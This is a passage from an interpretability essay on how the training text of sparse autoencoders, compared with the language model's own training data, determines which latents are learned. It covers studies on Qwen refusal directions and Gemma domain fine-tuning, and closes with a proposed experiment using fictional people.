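*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes a more controlled comparison on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The researchers trained one SAE on the Pile, a large general collection of text, and another on conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The researchers then tested how well each could rebuild the model's refusal direction, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

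A single latent from the chat SAE matched this direction at least as well as 32 latents from the Pile SAE combined. The chat SAE's most relevant latents fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Those from the Pile SAE were harder to interpret, and one often fired on line breaks in text about chemistry. The researchers attribute this to harmful instructions being rarer in the Pile than text that mentions harm in general, which would make it wasteful for the SAE to use a latent on the instructions.

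Specialising had a cost. Each SAE explained less of the variance on the other kind of text:

| SAE trained on | Variance explained on chats | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

We would expect this if concepts compete for a limited number of latents, since more latents for chat would leave fewer for other concepts.

The same researchers then trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen, which had not gone through chat training, again using chats for one and the Pile for the other. The SAE trained on the base model with chats rebuilt the refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with the Pile, so the SAE's training text mattered more than the version of the model.

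This study seems to come closest to separating the two causes, but its datasets differed more than its models did. Chats are very different from the Pile, while chat training usually changes a model's activations only modestly. The same group had earlier found that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models. The model's data might play a larger role in a comparison between two models trained on different text from the start. The study also followed one direction instead of many concepts with known frequencies, and trained only one SAE for each combination.

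### Do the new latents correspond to rare features?

*Decoding Dark Matter* tests a method that takes less compute: continuing an existing SAE's training on text about one subject. The physics experiment started with an SAE for Google's Gemma-2b that had 16,384 latents and had been trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The researchers searched OpenWebText for passages similar to 9,200 tokens from physics papers and found 13.9 million tokens. The SAE therefore continued training on the same kind of text as before, but with far more physics in it.

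A token counts as covered if it is among the ten output tokens that at least one latent promotes most strongly. The share of tokens covered was measured for each band of token frequency in the physics papers. The SAE fine-tuned on the selected passages covered many more of the rare tokens, often physics terms, than one fine-tuned on all of OpenWebText.

They also changed the loss, because an average over tokens gives little weight to rare ones. The tilted loss replaces the average of the losses Lᵢ with

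(1/t) × log(average of e^(tLᵢ))

where a larger t gives more weight to the tokens with the largest losses. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 10. In an ordinary average, the last token gets 0.1% of the weight in training. With t = 1, it gets e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 999e), or 89%. Fine-tuning with this loss increased the share of rare physics tokens among those covered, though the latents also fired more broadly. The method favours tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly, which need not be rare.

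In a separate test, the researchers used latents to remove gender information from a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses partly by gender. Its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with SAEs fine-tuned on similar biographies. The fine-tuned SAEs also had more active latents on this text, 908 compared with 602 for the general SAEs. But retraining the classifier removed most of the advantage, with accuracies of 89.0% for the general SAEs and 89.5% for the fine-tuned ones. The test is also weak evidence about the cut-off because gender and profession aren't rare concepts.

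*Domain-specific SAEs* casts doubt on whether fine-tuning creates new latents. In its experiments on the same language model, fine-tuning a general SAE on textbooks in subjects such as biology and mathematics improved its reconstruction of textbook activations but barely changed its latents. Their firing frequencies on OpenWebText were so similar before and after fine-tuning that the two histograms overlapped, and the texts that activated them most strongly led to the same interpretations.

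The two results may be compatible. A small change in a latent's output direction could bring a physics term into its top ten without changing when the latent fires. In that case, *Decoding Dark Matter* would have measured existing latents whose output directions had shifted slightly towards physics, not latents dedicated to rare physics concepts.

A different method did find new latents. The researcher left the general SAE unchanged and trained a second, smaller SAE on the part of the textbook activations that the first one failed to reconstruct. The second SAE's latents were less similar to the existing ones and typically fired much less often on OpenWebText. In a blind test, human raters judged them more specific to the subject than latents from a small SAE trained directly on the textbooks. One latent responded to associativity, the rule that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), and never fired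 on the OpenWebText sample.

That latent shows why it matters which text we count concepts in. Associativity may be very rare on ordinary web pages but fairly common in the text that trained Gemma. If so, a latent for it would be missing from a general SAE because of the text used to train the SAE, not because Gemma's training text had too few examples.

Training on one subject should also let a smaller SAE cover rarer concepts. If medical writing makes up 1% of a general collection, a medical term is about 100 times as frequent in the medical writing as in the whole collection. If the cut-off stays near 1/N in whatever text the SAE trains on, a medical SAE with 100,000 live latents should cover medical terms about as well as a general SAE with 10 million.

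*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on medical text learn latents that are more specific and interpretable than Gemma Scope's medical latents. It also concludes that such SAEs can learn all the features the domain requires, because their reconstructions leave little structured error. But rare features contribute very little to the average error, so an SAE can miss many of them and still reconstruct activations well.

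All of these comparisons call for caution because a new latent doesn't always correspond to a feature of the model. When the text covers a narrow subject, an SAE may split a few general features into many latents, each covering a small cluster of similar passages. Those latents would reflect the text more than the model.

The other problem is that SAEs can differ by chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. With about 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. So if two SAEs trained on different collections differed in 70% of their latents, that would not be evidence that the text mattered. The gap of more than 32 latents to one in the refusal study is harder to attribute to chance, particularly since the study used ReLU SAEs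 trained with a sparsity penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than TopK SAEs.

Selecting text can also change the norms of the activations used for training, as well as concept frequencies. Ghosh and colleagues found that choosing activations for diversity shifted training towards those with large norms. This often improved automatic interpretability scores, but random sampling gave better reconstructions. A topic could therefore gain latents either because it has become more common or because its activations are large.

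### The missing experiment

To separate the two causes, one would vary how often a concept occurs in the model's text and in the SAE's text independently. The possible explanations then make different predictions:

| Frequency in the model's text | Frequency in the SAE's text | Only the SAE's text matters | Only the model's text matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Latent | Latent | Latent |
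| High | Low | No latent | Latent | No latent |
| Low | High | Latent | No latent | No latent |
| Low | Low | No latent | No latent | No latent |

The Sonnet experiment covers only the top and bottom rows, where all three explanations agree. If both kinds of text matter and have the same concept frequencies, the measured cut-off is roughly the higher of the two limits. With an SAE limit of 83 per billion and a model limit of 1 per billion, the measured cut-off would be close to 83 per billion, and we couldn't infer the model's limit from it.

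A clean version of the test could use 1,000 fictional people with invented names and a few fixed facts each, such as a birthplace and an occupation. Researchers would randomly assign each person two frequencies, one for the model's text and one for the SAE's. Each frequency would be 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mentions per billion tokens. Each of the 16 combinations would have about 62 people, enough to estimate the share that have a latent to within about 6 percentage points. Because the assignment is random, common names would not differ systematically from rare ones in any other way.

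The fictional people's frequencies should extend above and below both expected cut-offs. If a small model trained on 10 billion tokens needed about as many examples as the number of co-occurrences OLMo-1B needed, its cut-off would be near 445 per billion. An SAE with a million live latents would have a cut-off near 1,000 per billion. If each mention came with 50 tokens of text, the fictional people would take up about 14% of each collection, so one model and one SAE collection would be enough for the whole grid. Training several SAEs from different random starts would show how much of the result is due to chance.

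One would also need to check, without using an SAE, what the model has learned. Asking the model for a person's birthplace tests its knowledge of that person, and training a simple classifier on the activations tests whether they distinguish that person from others. If the classifier succeeds but the SAE has no latent for the person, the SAE is causing the cut-off. If both tests fail, the limit is probably in the model.

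A further group of names should appear only in the SAE's training text. The language model would have been trained on nothing about these people, but its activations would still reflect the spelling of their names and the surrounding words, and an SAE might learn latents for the names from that alone. The share of these names with a latent would show how often a latent that seems to represent a person only detects a string of characters.
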